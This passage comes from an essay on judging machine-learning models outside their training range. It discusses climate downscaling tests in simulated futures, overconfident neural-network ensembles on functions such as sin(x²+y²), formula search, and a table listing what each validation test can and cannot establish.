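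Pseudo-reality tests are particularly useful for comparing inputs when historical data can't show which is better. A modeller could train one downscaling model with specific humidity and another with relative humidity, then see which one reproduces the simulated change in rainfall. González-Abad and Baño-Medina tested only one set of inputs, so their results do not show how much of the summer error came from that choice. Beucler and colleagues compared inputs on simulated planets and found that transforming the inputs made a large difference.

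The result also depends on the simulator. In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026) combined simulations from three global models, each refined by two or three regional ones. Regional models driven by the same global model gave considerably different results, even after the researchers averaged them to a coarse grid. Part of the difference is chance variation in the weather. The rest arises because the models represent clouds and other small-scale processes differently, and because the land surface may respond to the atmosphere in one model but stay fixed in another. A downscaling model that passes with one simulator could therefore fail with another. Repeating the test with several simulators is a sensible precaution, though it would not reveal an error they all share.

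### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

An ensemble's disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between its members. If all of them continue a curve in the same wrong direction, their predictions will still agree closely. Rocha and colleagues demonstrated this with networks trained to predict 1/r², where r is a point's distance from the origin. Networks given each point's two coordinates had an average error of 2.42 at unseen distances, but their disagreement was only 9% of that error. Their agreement was no evidence that they were right, because ReLU networks all continue in straight lines.

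Another ensemble calculated r first and learned only from that. Because the target does not depend on direction, this ensemble's error in unseen directions was 0.046, about the same as on familiar points, and its disagreement was larger than the error. At unseen distances, however, the error was 4.88, twice that of the ensemble with plain coordinates, and disagreement was again an unreliable guide to the error. Using r removed the need to extrapolate to new directions but not to new distances, and the ensemble's disagreement did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

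Rocha and colleagues' main example uses the target sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the queries lay between 2.2 and 4. Since the sine repeats every 2π, some queries have the same answer as a training point nearer the origin. These queries fall into two bands, at distances of about 2.7 to 3.3 and 3.7 to 4, and make up 56.3% of the total. Rocha and colleagues call them "determined" because anyone who knows that the function repeats in x² + y² can work out their answers from the training data.

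An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the determined queries, whose answers the training data already contained, and 4.21 on the others, although the true values all lie between −1 and 1. In both groups, the networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of their error, so it badly understated how wrong they were. In a random pair with one query of each kind, the determined query was further from the training data 69% of the time and drew more disagreement 67% of the time. Distance and disagreement therefore both tended to rank the queries backwards, marking the determined ones as less reliable.

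Rocha and colleagues rightly conclude that a warning added to a fitted network cannot reveal what the data determine, but their example is weaker evidence against distance measures than it seems. The networks were badly wrong on both groups and slightly worse on the determined one, so a distance measure that rejected every query would have been right about them. It would have been wrong only about a model that represented the function as repeating. The ensemble's overconfidence is the more serious practical problem. Here, checking whether predictions lay between −1 and 1 would have caught it, because they were off by an average of 4 or more and some must have fallen outside that range.

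A search through explicit formulas gave a better internal warning. It recovered sin(x² + y²) to within machine precision. With sine removed from the available operations, the best formula had a mean squared error of 0.022 on the training data. That formula still beat its nearest rival by a comfortable statistical margin, so only the size of its error showed that something was missing. This warning depends on nearly noise-free data, because with enough noise a wrong formula can fit as well as the right one.

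### What the tests can rule out

The invented weather station described earlier shows how the tests complement each other. Specific and relative humidity predict rain there equally well until the air warms. Specific humidity then rises to 7.84 g/kg, while relative humidity stays at 80%.

Withholding the most humid fifth of the training days would not reveal a problem, because both models fit a perfect straight line. A range check on either input would also miss it if the training data include some nearly saturated days, because specific humidity would then have reached almost 8 g/kg in training. A distance measure that uses both inputs would flag the warm day, because a relative humidity of 80% had never occurred with 7.84 g/kg, but it would not show whether to expect more rain or less. Testing the models in a simulated future where rainfall follows the assumed relation would show that one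 predicts too little rain and the other too much, though a simulator that misrepresented storms could make the wrong model look better.

| Test | What a failure rules out | What a pass cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | accuracy on familiar cases | accuracy anywhere outside the training range |
| Withheld edge | a correct continuation even over a short distance | predictions further out, or after correlated inputs separate |
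| Withheld region or hospital | a relation that is the same in all known groups | accuracy in a group that differs in a new way |
| Near-boundary comparison | the candidates with clearly higher error | that the remaining candidate is correct |
| Distance from the training data | relying on the cross-validation error for that case | that omitted variables have stayed the same |
| Simulated future | a correct response even to the simulated change | that the real system will respond like the simulation |
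| Ensemble disagreement | a single answer fixed by the data and the method | that an answer shared by all members is true |
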